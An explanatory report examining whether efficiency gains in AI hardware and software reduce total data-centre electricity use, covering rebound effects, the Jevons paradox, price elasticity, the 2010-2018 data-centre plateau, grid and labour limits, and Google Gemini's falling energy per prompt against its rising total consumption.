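# Whether efficiency gains relieve the power, planning and labour limits on AI computing

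## How efficiency, demand and physical limits fit together

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but demand for computing has grown faster. Data centres' electricity use rose from about 270 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2020 to about 485 TWh in 2025, some 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency estimates charted by Our World in Data. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to take 31 per cent of data-centre power in 2026, up from roughly 20 per cent a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reports.

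Suppose a company halves the electricity its models use per request. It can then answer the same number of requests with half the electricity, or twice as many with the same amount. The lower cost may even attract so many new customers that the company ends up using more electricity than before.

### Energy per task and the number of tasks

The arithmetic behind all these outcomes fits on one line:

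total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, base a model of American power demand on the same product. They multiply AI output, counted in arithmetic operations, by the electricity each operation takes, including cooling and networking. For example, a company that handles 1 million tasks a day at 1 watt-hour (Wh) each would use 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. At half a watt-hour per task, it would use 500 kWh for 1 million tasks, 1,000 kWh for 2 million and 1,500 kWh for 3 million.

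Tasks vary in size, however. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh, and notes that AI agents use substantially more because they read more, reason longer and write more. AI companies count and bill this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If tasks grow, energy per task can rise even as energy per token falls. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that cheaper queries could raise total energy use by leading to longer outputs and token-heavy workflows. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) follows the IEA in treating efficiency, the number of users and the intensity of each use as separate causes of total energy use.

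### Rebound, backfire and Jevons's coal

Economists call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound effect. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, writes it as

rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100 per cent

For the company above, halving the energy per task should save 500 kWh a day. If cheaper service raises use to 1.3 million tasks, the company consumes 650 kWh and saves only 350, a rebound of 30 per cent. At 2 million tasks it saves nothing, and the rebound is 100 per cent. At 2.3 million it uses 1,150 kWh, 150 more than before the improvement, and the rebound is 130 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

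Rising energy use does not by itself prove backfire. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, define rebound relative to the energy people would have used had they not responded to the efficiency gain. Suppose the company's use grows from 1 million to 3 million tasks, but 2.5 million of them would have come anyway, because the models got better or more people heard of them. Those 2.5 million tasks would have taken 2,500 kWh at the old efficiency and 1,250 kWh at the new one. The company actually uses 1,500 kWh, so it saves 1,000 of the expected 1,250 kWh. The rebound is 20 per cent, even though consumption has risen by half since the start.

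In AI those other reasons are large. Ostrovsky attributes the growth in energy use to bigger models, which attract more customers because they are more capable, and finds that this outweighs the savings from better software and chips. In Kim and colleagues' model, changing the assumed response to price moved electricity use by no more than 5 per cent either way. Raising the assumed response to income (how much more AI people buy as they grow richer) increased mid-century demand by about 150 per cent. The researchers chose both assumptions, so the result shows which one matters more in their model but not which one is true.

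The classic case for backfire comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried in 1865 that Britain would exhaust its coal. He gave a chapter of *The Coal Question* to "the economy of fuel". In a passage that Knowledge Problem's *Efficiency, Conservation, and the Inescapable Jevons Paradox* reprints, he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. He gave the example of a blast furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron, which raises profits and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved. Coal use in Britain did rise as steam engines improved. But industry was expanding for many reasons at once, so that record has the same gap as the company's 3 million tasks, because nobody observed how much coal Britain would have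 used with its old engines.

### Why backfire needs an elasticity above one

The step in Jevons's chain that can fail is buyers' response to the lower price. Price elasticity of demand measures that response as the percentage rise in use for a 1 per cent fall in price, given here as a positive number. Demand is elastic above one and inelastic below it.

Suppose energy per task halves and customers receive the whole saving, so the price halves too. With a constant price elasticity of demand of 0.5, use rises by a factor of 1.41 and total energy falls to 71 per cent of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, use doubles and total energy is unchanged. With 1.5, use rises by a factor of 2.83 and total energy rises to 141 per cent. The threshold is 1 because price and energy per task fall in proportion, so total energy is proportional to total spending. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*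 (2026) derives the spending part of this result for AI tokens, showing that total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity exceeds 1.

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, reach much the same threshold from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners burn electricity on calculations that have no other use. Some computer scientists have proposed letting miners earn the same reward for saleable computing instead, which sounds like pure saving. Hull and Sattath point out that the reward then works as a subsidy and makes computing cheaper to buy. In their worked example the elasticity is 3 at the old price and the reward equals a quarter of existing spending on computing. The price drops by a sixth, use rises by half, and total electricity goes up by 20 per cent even though the useless calculations have stopped. (The threshold in that example is 1.25, a little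 above one, because the subsidy thins out as more computing shares it.)

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that a direct rebound requires an efficiency gain and elastic demand. That is too strong if "elastic" means an elasticity above one, which only backfire requires. Any response to price offsets some of the saving. Their larger argument is that AI models which reason step by step have no saturation point. Human attention limited earlier uses of computing, but a reasoning model keeps improving as it gets more computation, so its owners will reinvest any gain in deeper reasoning. This is a plausible account of why the elasticity might be high, but it depends on willingness to pay, and customers with budgets can stop buying better answers well before the answers stop improving.

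Efficiency savings also don't always reach the price in full. DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review for the British energy department, lists the reasons. Firms under strong competition tend to pass savings on, while firms with less competition can keep them as profit. They may later spend that profit on expansion, which brings back some of the rebound. Contracts can also keep prices fixed for a while.

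For computing, the nearest general evidence comes from cloud services that rent out virtual machines. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013 and newer ones of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 and about 0.5. The newer figures would make demand for rented computing inelastic today, but none of these studies isolates AI.

### Rebound in cars, factories and whole economies

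The evidence is strongest for cars. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which pools 1,120 estimates from 74 studies, finds that drivers of more efficient cars lose about 10 to 12 per cent of the fuel saving in the short run, and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run, by driving more. The evidence for industry is much weaker. DESNZ found only seventeen usable studies, with estimates from 1 per cent to more than 200 per cent. The type of economic model explained more of that spread than any other factor, with one family of models giving 1 to 25 per cent and another 18 to 134 per cent.

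Estimates for whole economies are higher because they include indirect and macroeconomic effects as well as the direct effect (the owner of an efficient car drives further). In the indirect effect, the owner spends the money saved on something else that takes energy to make. In the macroeconomic effect, lower fuel demand cuts the price of fuel for everybody. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that simulate entire economies and found an average rebound of 58 per cent, with results ranging from about 12 to over 200 per cent. Twelve studies using other methods averaged 71 per cent. They conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of expected savings. Santetti, using American data, estimates a rebound of close to 100 per cent, with the saving gone within about three years.

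None of these numbers transfers neatly to AI. The car figure is the right kind of quantity because it measures a direct response within one activity, but driving takes up hours of a person's day and a query mostly does not. The economy-wide figures cover much that is unrelated to computing. One observation by Brockway and colleagues does apply to AI. The simulations they reviewed assume that efficiency saves only energy, whereas real technologies often save other inputs too, which could make the rebound larger. In AI, which inputs a gain saves depends on where in the system it comes from.

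### Three kinds of efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same result from less computation, for instance with a smaller model, a better design, or software that sends easy requests to a model that needs less computation. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* predicts that algorithmic efficiency will bring the largest savings in answering requests. Hardware efficiency is the computation a chip delivers per watt.

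Building overhead is the power a site uses for anything other than its computing equipment, mostly cooling. Engineers measure it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the equipment, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. Wiesner and colleagues note that the largest operators have been stuck at around 1.1. At a PUE of 1.14, eliminating the overhead entirely would save only 12 per cent of the electricity. PUE also doesn't account for what happens inside the equipment, so a cluster can have an excellent PUE while much of its capacity is unused. interface's *From Chips to Grids* reports that clusters shared by several clients typically use 30 to 40 per cent of their capacity, while cooling and networking run on regardless.

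Per task, each kind of gain saves different things:

| Gain | Chips | Electricity | Land | Construction labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Saves | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| Hardware | Fewer chips if each is faster, though each may cost more | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| Building overhead (lower PUE) | No saving | Saves, up to 12 per cent from a PUE of 1.14 | Little saving | Little saving, and liquid cooling can add work |

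Land and labour appear in the upper two rows because both depend largely on a site's megawatts, so a task that needs fewer megawatts needs less of both. These savings apply only to data centres not yet built, because electricians have already done the work on existing halls.

The columns account for very different shares of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. It assumes a PUE of 1.14, equipment running at 71 per cent of full load and electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh. Those inputs imply about 7.1 TWh a year and a power bill of roughly $590 million, which is 7 per cent of the total. Electricity's share depends on how quickly the computing equipment wears out or goes out of date. If the equipment lasts three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and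 electricity falls below 5 per cent of that. If it lasts seven years, the share is a little over 8 per cent. The model also assumes that the site runs entirely on grid power, so a data centre with its own gas turbines would have a different bill.

So a gain that saves only electricity hardly changes the price. Halving the electricity per task alone lowers the cost of the task by 3.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5 and full pass-through, use rises by 5.5 per cent, and nearly all of the energy saving remains. Backfire, a rise in total energy use, would require an implausibly high elasticity of more than 19. An algorithmic gain that halves the computation per task also halves the chips, electricity and building space needed, so the price can fall by half. If it does, the same elasticity of 1.5 multiplies use by 2.83 and raises total energy use by 41 per cent. Hardware gains fall somewhere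 between these two cases, depending on what the new chips cost.

### Power, permission and labour

Money is only one constraint on a data centre, and when a physical limit binds, the price of electricity matters much less.

The power limit on AI computing is the number of megawatts available at a particular place by a particular date. World totals are a poor guide to it, since a small number of grids serve most of the demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares 30 GW, about the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, with national generating fleets. It would be around 25 per cent of Japan's, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. A site also needs a grid connection, the approved and built link through which it may draw a given amount of power. Ostrovsky describes these connections as a bottleneck that has pushed companies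 into generating their own electricity, usually from gas. Efficiency directly affects how much power a site needs, which is its tasks per hour times the energy per task. A million tasks an hour need one megawatt at 1 Wh each, and half a megawatt at 0.5 Wh each.

Planning permission is decided site by site. A council or state regulator considers a building's noise, water use and perhaps its turbines, and can refuse the whole project. Tom's Hardware counts more than 75 blocked projects, worth $130 billion. Better chips can reduce the number of sites a company needs for a given amount of work, or help it make the case for one, but they do not turn a refusal into partial approval. Under a moratorium, a temporary official halt on approving or building data centres, a company can add computing in that place only inside its existing buildings.

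The skilled labour needed to build a data centre depends on how much power it will carry. Electricians and pipefitters install switchgear, cable and cooling loops to suit that power, and their work is the same however many tokens each megawatt later yields. If a region's workers can fit out 500 megawatts a year, chips that do twice the work per watt double the computing the region gains each year, but the workers can still fit out only 500 megawatts. Efficiency frees workers only if companies respond by building fewer megawatts.

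### A year's energy and an hour's power

Most published figures for data centres are in terawatt-hours, which measure energy, or power added up over time. A site that draws 100 megawatts continuously uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. One that draws 200 megawatts for half the hours uses the same amount but needs a connection twice as large. The gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model averages about 0.8 GW over the year, but with its overhead it can draw 1.14 GW, and the grid has to be able to supply that in its worst hour.

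A small cut in annual energy use can free a large amount of capacity if it comes at the grid's peak. Ostrovsky cites a proposal for American data centres to become flexible loads, which agree to shut down partially at those times. This would cut their annual energy use by 0.25 per cent and open up 76 GW of spare capacity. A load of 76 GW running all year would use about 666 TWh, and 0.25 per cent of that is under 2 TWh, or some 22 hours at full draw. An efficiency gain of 10 per cent, spread evenly over the year, would save forty times as much energy but still leave 68 GW of demand at the peak. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be reducing their load at peak times if it were easy.

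Peak power also explains a rebound that does not depend on cheaper electricity. Some operators are power-limited, meaning they have more customers than they can serve and no more power to run chips. When such an operator halves its energy per task, it serves twice as many tasks through the same connection and uses as much electricity as before. The rebound is 100 per cent whatever the price elasticity, for as long as the queue lasts, and it cannot go higher at that site until the operator gets more power. The operator has good reason to seek that power, since it already spends about $8.5 million a year on each megawatt and must expect to earn more than that. If an operator without a queue makes the same improvement, it leaves half its connection unused and can delay building its next site.

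## Data centres from 2010 to 2018: six times the computing on almost the same electricity

Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) in the world's data centres grew to 6.5 times its earlier level, while the data centres' electricity use rose by 6 per cent. This is the strongest case in computing of efficiency holding down total energy use. The estimate comes from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*. Jonathan Koomey, one of the paper's five authors, gives the electricity totals in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) as 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, about 1 per cent of the world's electricity.

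### Counting machines instead of traffic

No official body compiles global figures for data-centre electricity use, so researchers have to model it. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that some researchers extrapolate, scaling up an old estimate using something easier to observe, such as internet traffic or investment. Several widely cited analyses of this kind claimed that data centres' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Masanet and colleagues set out to correct them.

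In their own bottom-up model, they estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in each type of data centre, multiplied those numbers by the electricity each device used, and added the cooling and power losses typical of that type. Traffic is a poor guide to electricity use because most of a network's electricity goes on keeping the equipment running, however much data it carries. UC Santa Barbara's news service compares the internet to a train, which doesn't need twice the energy to carry twice the passengers.

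Researchers can also use a total built this way to identify impossible claims. One widely repeated figure for the emissions from half an hour of Netflix was based on data centres using about 370 TWh a year to stream Netflix. Masanet and Lei point out that this is 1.8 times their estimate for all the world's data centres combined.

The estimate that electricity use barely rose is less certain than the efficiency gain, though. The data-centre researcher David Mytton co-authored a review of 258 published estimates and found only two research groups with credible global models. Their estimates for 2020 differ by a factor of two, according to his page *How much energy do data centers use?*, with Masanet's group at 196 TWh and the Borderstep institute at 400 TWh. Mytton also lists estimates for the European Union that rise by 42 per cent, from 53.9 TWh in 2010 to 76.8 TWh in 2018. If the world's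 use had also risen by 42 per cent, electricity per instance would still have fallen by 78 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the *Science* paper.

American figures support the plateau. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research centre, concluded in 2016 that data centres' electricity use had levelled off in 2010 at just under 2 per cent of the national total, after rising rapidly for more than a decade, as Chao (2016) reported. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

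### Where the savings came from

Electricity use per computing instance fell 84 per cent over eight years, or 20 per cent a year. The *Science* paper, which Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* (2020) quotes, puts recent annual efficiency gains in aviation and industry an order of magnitude lower.

Part of the saving came from buildings. Koomey reports that average PUE dropped by 25 per cent. From a starting value of about 2.1, that gives about 1.6 in 2018, and the two totals then divide as follows:

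| | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment (TWh) | 92 | 130 | +41% |
| Overhead: cooling, power conversion (TWh) | 102 | 75 | −26% |
| Total (TWh) | 194 | 205 | +6% |
| Average PUE | 2.1 | 1.6 | −25% |

At the old PUE, the equipment of 2018 would have brought total electricity use to about 274 TWh, so more efficient buildings saved about 69 TWh that year. Improvements in the computing equipment saved far more, since the 2018 workload would have taken about 1,260 TWh had nothing improved since 2010. Better equipment cut energy per instance by around 17 per cent a year, and lower overhead cut it by another 3.5 per cent a year.

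Most of the equipment saving came from running more applications on each server. Virtualisation software lets one physical server host many applications, whereas companies had often given each application its own server. The world's stock of servers grew by only 30 per cent while the number of application instances grew 6.5-fold, so the average server hosted five times as many.

Busier servers use less electricity for the same work because an idle server still draws power. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates a server's power use by averaging its working and idle power, weighted by how busy it is. It assumes that an ordinary idle server draws at least 30 per cent of its maximum power. At 30 per cent, a server that is 10 per cent busy draws 37 per cent of its maximum and one that is 50 per cent busy draws 65 per cent,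 so the busier server does five times the work on 1.8 times the electricity.

Newer hardware also helped. Koomey estimates that servers' energy intensity fell by a factor of four. This overlaps with the fivefold gain in applications per server, because a machine that computes more per watt has room for more applications. Energy per terabyte of storage fell by almost a factor of ten, but capacity grew 26-fold, so storage drives must have used more than twice as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010.

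Servers became fuller and overhead fell because computing moved from companies' own server rooms to large cloud sites. Cloud operators can invest in better cooling, and they pool customers whose busy hours differ. Dale Sartor of Berkeley Lab credits this shift with most of the decade's gains. In the United States, in-house data centres used more than 60 per cent of server electricity in 2014 and nearly 10 per cent by 2023, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

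### Does the plateau disprove Jevons?

The record from 2010 to 2018 disproves the claim that efficiency always raises consumption by a lot, since energy per computing instance fell to a sixth of its old level and total electricity use barely changed. The rebound could still have been large. Consolidation saved servers as well as electricity, so it could make computing much cheaper, and some of the 6.5-fold growth in computing probably came from that.

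The *Science* paper cannot separate this growth from growth that would have come anyway. Its model estimates the electricity behind the workloads of each year. It does not estimate how many workloads people would have run if servers and buildings had stayed as they were in 2010, and the rebound depends entirely on that number:

| Instances in 2018 with no efficiency gain (2010 = 1) | Electricity they would have needed | Implied rebound |
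|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 TWh | 107% |
| 1.5 | 291 TWh | 65% |
| 2 | 388 TWh | 44% |
| 4 | 776 TWh | 12% |
| 6.5 | 1,261 TWh | 0% |

If the number of instances would have doubled even without the efficiency gains, they would have needed 388 TWh at the old efficiency and 63 TWh at the new one, an expected saving of 325 TWh. Actual use was 205 TWh, a saving of 183 TWh, so 44 per cent of the expected saving was lost.

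The efficiency gains would have backfired, raising total electricity use, only if instances would otherwise have grown by less than 6 per cent in eight years. That is hard to believe, because smartphones and video streaming spread across the world in that period. But with 2010 servers, running the same applications would have meant buying five times as many machines, and the expense would have held demand back. The top row is therefore too pessimistic and the bottom row too generous, but the evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

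### How the flat period ended

The break is clearest in the American figures. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, give the numbers up to 2023 and Smith and colleagues those after it:

| Year | US data-centre electricity |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | about 60 TWh a year |
| 2018 | 76 TWh |
| 2023 | 176 TWh |
| 2024 | 192 TWh |
| 2025 | about 234 TWh (partly projected) |

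Data centres' share of national electricity rose from 1.9 per cent in 2018 to 4.7 per cent in 2024. Smith and colleagues have since lowered the estimates for earlier years, mainly because analysts cut their counts of AI chips shipped. Their growth rate of 14 per cent for 2024 implies that data centres used about 168 TWh in 2023, not 176 TWh. Other estimates for 2025 range from just over 200 TWh in *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) to 256 TWh from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, in E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*.

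Shehabi and colleagues date the turn to 2017, when the number of installed servers began to grow and servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI, became common enough to affect the total. AI was only part of the cause, because ordinary computing also needed many more machines. In Smith and colleagues' model, the United States had 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million carried AI chips. The stock without AI chips grew by about 64 per cent in six years, although some of those machines also do AI work. By comparison, the world's whole stock grew by 30 per cent over the eight years of the plateau.

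Some of the added computing had moved into data centres from elsewhere. *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* finds that data centres' share of all computing electricity grew from 2016 to 2022, and attributes the growth to cloud computing.

Gains in building efficiency also contributed less than before. The average American PUE fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, a cut of about 6 per cent. Overhead electricity had shrunk worldwide during the plateau, but in the United States it roughly doubled, from about 27 TWh in 2018 to 60 TWh in 2024.

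### Were the largest savings available only once?

Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the main source of past savings, moving out of inefficient server rooms, is gone. Companies can make that move only once, and the big AI labs never had to because they started in modern cloud-scale buildings.

The data support his view on buildings. Smith and colleagues estimate that American sites serving AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, and they expect it to fall only to 1.136 by 2030. Older sites still have room to improve, but if every data centre in the country had matched the AI sites in 2024, the saving would have been about 40 TWh. That is less than the 42 TWh of growth in their main estimate for 2025 alone.

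The move to the cloud has not finished either. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts companies' own sites at 56 per cent of world capacity in 2018 and 32 per cent at the end of 2025. Migration continued while electricity use rose sharply, so running out of old server rooms to close cannot fully explain the rise; demand grew faster than migration could save electricity.

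Mytton's argument is weaker for the machines inside the buildings. AI servers that answer users' requests may be as underused as the old server rooms were. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will reach only 20 per cent utilisation by 2030, because operators must own enough of them for the busiest hour, while servers that train models run at 80 per cent. These assumptions come from industry experts, and nobody has published measurements to confirm them. If they are right, operators could still make the kind of saving that virtualisation once brought. With idle power at 20 per cent of the maximum, raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent would cut electricity per unit of work by 28 per cent. This would be harder than in the 2010s, because chatbot users won't wait until night for an answer. Mytton himself expects further gains from better chips, model designs and scheduling, and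 from smaller models that do more of the work.

### Koomey and Masanet on forecasts

Koomey has been correcting forecasts of runaway computer electricity use since the 1990s boom. In 1999 a *Forbes* article claimed that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity and all computers 13 per cent, and that computers' share would reach half within 10 to 20 years. Koomey's own work put the shares at 1 and 3 per cent. He retold the story to Ohio manufacturers in an August 2026 talk, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, and argued that today's mainstream forecasts are probably at the high end of what will happen. He said that AI companies still charge less than their services cost, though that is changing, that bigger models may stop paying for themselves, and that local rules and power shortages will slow construction. He gave no figure of his own, but told the audience that nobody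 knows how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now, and that planners should consider scenarios in which its use falls.

In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet (2026) make the positive case for efficiency. They write that companies bought whatever hardware they could get early in the AI boom, and began to care about efficiency only when shortages held them back. Something similar happened after 2000. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled in five years, operators turned to efficiency, and growth slowed until 2010 and then nearly stopped. Koomey and Masanet add that current technology is far from the physical limits of computing. Even the slower progress since 2000 has doubled the computation per kilowatt-hour at full load about every 2.6 years. That is about 31 per cent a year, enough to absorb the 26 per cent annual growth in instances during the plateau.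 Better software and smaller models would have to offset any faster growth, or electricity use would rise.

They reject the Jevons paradox as an explanation of the current rise. They think AI's electricity use is growing because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because computing has become more efficient. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how demand responds to price. They also write in the same article that AI researchers have often used efficiency gains to train even bigger models, which increased electricity use. For training, at least, that is by their account a rebound of more than 100 per cent.

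Koomey has commercial ties to the industry. His website lists AMD, Intel and Microsoft among his clients, and Microsoft co-produced the special report in which the 2026 article appeared. Even so, his record is better than that of the people he criticises. The *Science* paper said that known efficiency measures could offset only one more doubling of computing, which would take about three years at the pace of the 2010s, and Masanet warned of a possible sharp rise later in the decade. Others expected the plateau to last. An IEA analysis from the late 2010s projected that the world's data-centre electricity demand would stay flat to 2021 while the workload grew by 50 per cent.

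The comparison with 2000–2005 has one weakness. After 2005, operators could save electricity by moving computing out of wasteful buildings, but AI companies mostly no longer have that option. They can still use better chips, fuller servers and leaner models, but these save hardware as well as electricity and so carry a larger risk of rebound.

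## Google's Gemini: energy per prompt and total electricity use

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the electricity used by the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, from 7.91 Wh to 0.24 Wh. Yet its data centres used 38 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Few AI companies explain how they calculate energy per prompt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh, but did not say what he had counted.

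### What Google counted

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power drawn by every machine assigned to Gemini, including those running the small models that sort and route prompts. They added up the energy and divided it by the number of prompts. For May 2025 the median prompt came out as follows:

| Part of the system | Wh per prompt | Share |
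|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host machines (the processors and memory that feed the chips) | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy moments and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by the chips, on busy test machines. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh per prompt when they did the same for the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. They left out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's control.

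### Where the 33-fold fall came from

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy per prompt to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines, for a combined reduction of about 32-fold. The model improvements include designs that activate only a small part of a large model for each prompt, and calculations that use less precise numbers. Google also trains small models to imitate its large ones, and sometimes has a small model draft an answer for a larger one to check. To keep its machines busier, it processes many prompts at once and moves models between machines as demand shifts.

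Nearly all of this is algorithmic efficiency, and Google's emissions figures suggest that it saved chips as well as electricity. Google divides the emissions from manufacturing its hardware among prompts in proportion to the machine time each one uses. These emissions, combined with a small amount of direct emissions, fell 36-fold per prompt, so machine time per prompt must have fallen about as steeply as electricity use.

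Gemini started from a high level, though. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, less than half of what Gemini's median prompt used a year later. This left Google with more room to improve than its rivals. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the usual fall in energy per AI task at a factor of ten or more a year, so Google's reduction was unusually large.

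### What the median leaves out

Google's figure for the "median prompt" is the average energy per prompt of one model. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. This figure can jump when users move between models.

If 60 per cent of prompts go to a model that uses 2 Wh and 40 per cent to one that uses 0.2 Wh, the median is 2 Wh. If the larger model's share drops to 49 per cent, the median falls tenfold to 0.2 Wh, while the average falls only from 1.28 to 1.08 Wh. Google has not published the figures that would show how much of its 33-fold fall in the median came from this kind of shift.

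Elsworth and colleagues argue for the median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. That is a good reason to use the median when estimating the energy used by a typical user's prompt. But total energy includes everything the heavy prompts use, so estimating it requires multiplying the number of prompts by the average.

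Google has not published that number either, although its researchers needed it for their calculation. Their study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not images, video or Google's other AI services, and leaves training to future work. The data researcher Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, notes that even some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh to train, but a company also runs many experiments that never become products. In 2026 Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still gave the May 2025 result and noted that energy per prompt may change as models and users' habits change.

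### Google's total electricity use

Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres took 42.4 TWh, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. That is nearly 9 per cent of the IEA's estimate for all the world's data centres. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the data centres' increase over 2024 at 11.8 TWh. For the two years before, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google paper, give growth rates of 17 and 27 per cent, from which the earlier totals follow:

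| Year | Google's data centres | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 20.6 TWh | |
| 2023 | about 24.1 TWh | 17% |
| 2024 | about 30.6 TWh | 27% |
| 2025 | 42.4 TWh | 38% |

Growth in Google's electricity use therefore sped up during the period when the company made its largest published efficiency gains per prompt. These totals cover all of Google's products, including search, cloud services and Gemini.

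Google's token counts have risen faster still. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* gives 980 trillion for June 2025, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a later figure of over 3.2 quadrillion a month. But The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that these counts mostly measure computing effort. Reasoning models write long workings before they answer, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that one of Google's, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. If energy per token fell tenfold while tokens per answer rose 17-fold, each answer would take 70 per cent more energy.

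### How much use had to grow

If Google only answered median prompts, it would have needed to answer 33 times as many to keep its electricity use level, and about 46 times as many to raise it by 38 per cent. Chat alone cannot explain the rise. Using another 11.8 TWh a year would take 135 billion extra prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, or about 16 for every person on Earth. If the average prompt used ten times as much energy as the median, it would still take 13.5 billion a day, more than the roughly 10 billion searches Google handles.

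The same calculation works better for Google as a whole. Vahdat and colleagues report that Google's data centres delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2019. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity demand in 2025 was about 3.5 times its 2019 level, after a 37 per cent rise that year. Demand in 2024 was therefore about 2.6 times the 2019 level, so computing must have grown more than 15-fold, and efficiency gains offset most but not all of that growth.

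### A few agents can outweigh all the chat

Total electricity use depends as much on the kind of task as on the number of prompts. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of data centres' consumption. Video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

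Ritchie cites the benchmarks the IEA uses. A medium text query takes about 0.05 Wh, a long one about 0.3 Wh, and an agent task, in which the model makes four to six calls in sequence, around 50 Wh. These figures cover only the chips. She notes that including the rest of the site could double them, so an agent task may need 100 Wh in all. At that rate, 24 agent tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, as much as 10,000 median Gemini prompts.

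Take a service that handles a fixed number of tasks, with chat at 0.3 Wh and agent tasks at 50 Wh:

| Agent tasks as a share of all tasks | Average energy per task | Agents' share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 Wh | 0% |
| 0.6% | 0.60 Wh | 50% |
| 1% | 0.80 Wh | 63% |
| 5% | 2.79 Wh | 90% |
| 10% | 5.27 Wh | 95% |

If one task in every 168 is an agent task, agents use as much electricity as all the chat. This stays true however quickly efficiency improves, provided both kinds of task improve at the same rate. Suppose the electricity used per task falls to a tenth for both in a year, which is the IEA's minimum rate of improvement. If agents go from none of the tasks to 5.4 per cent of them over that year, the service uses as much electricity as before, even with no growth in the number of tasks.

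The threshold is a little higher for Gemini. With whole-site figures of 0.24 Wh for a prompt and 100 Wh for an agent task, sending about one task in thirteen to an agent would return the average to 7.91 Wh but hardly change the median.

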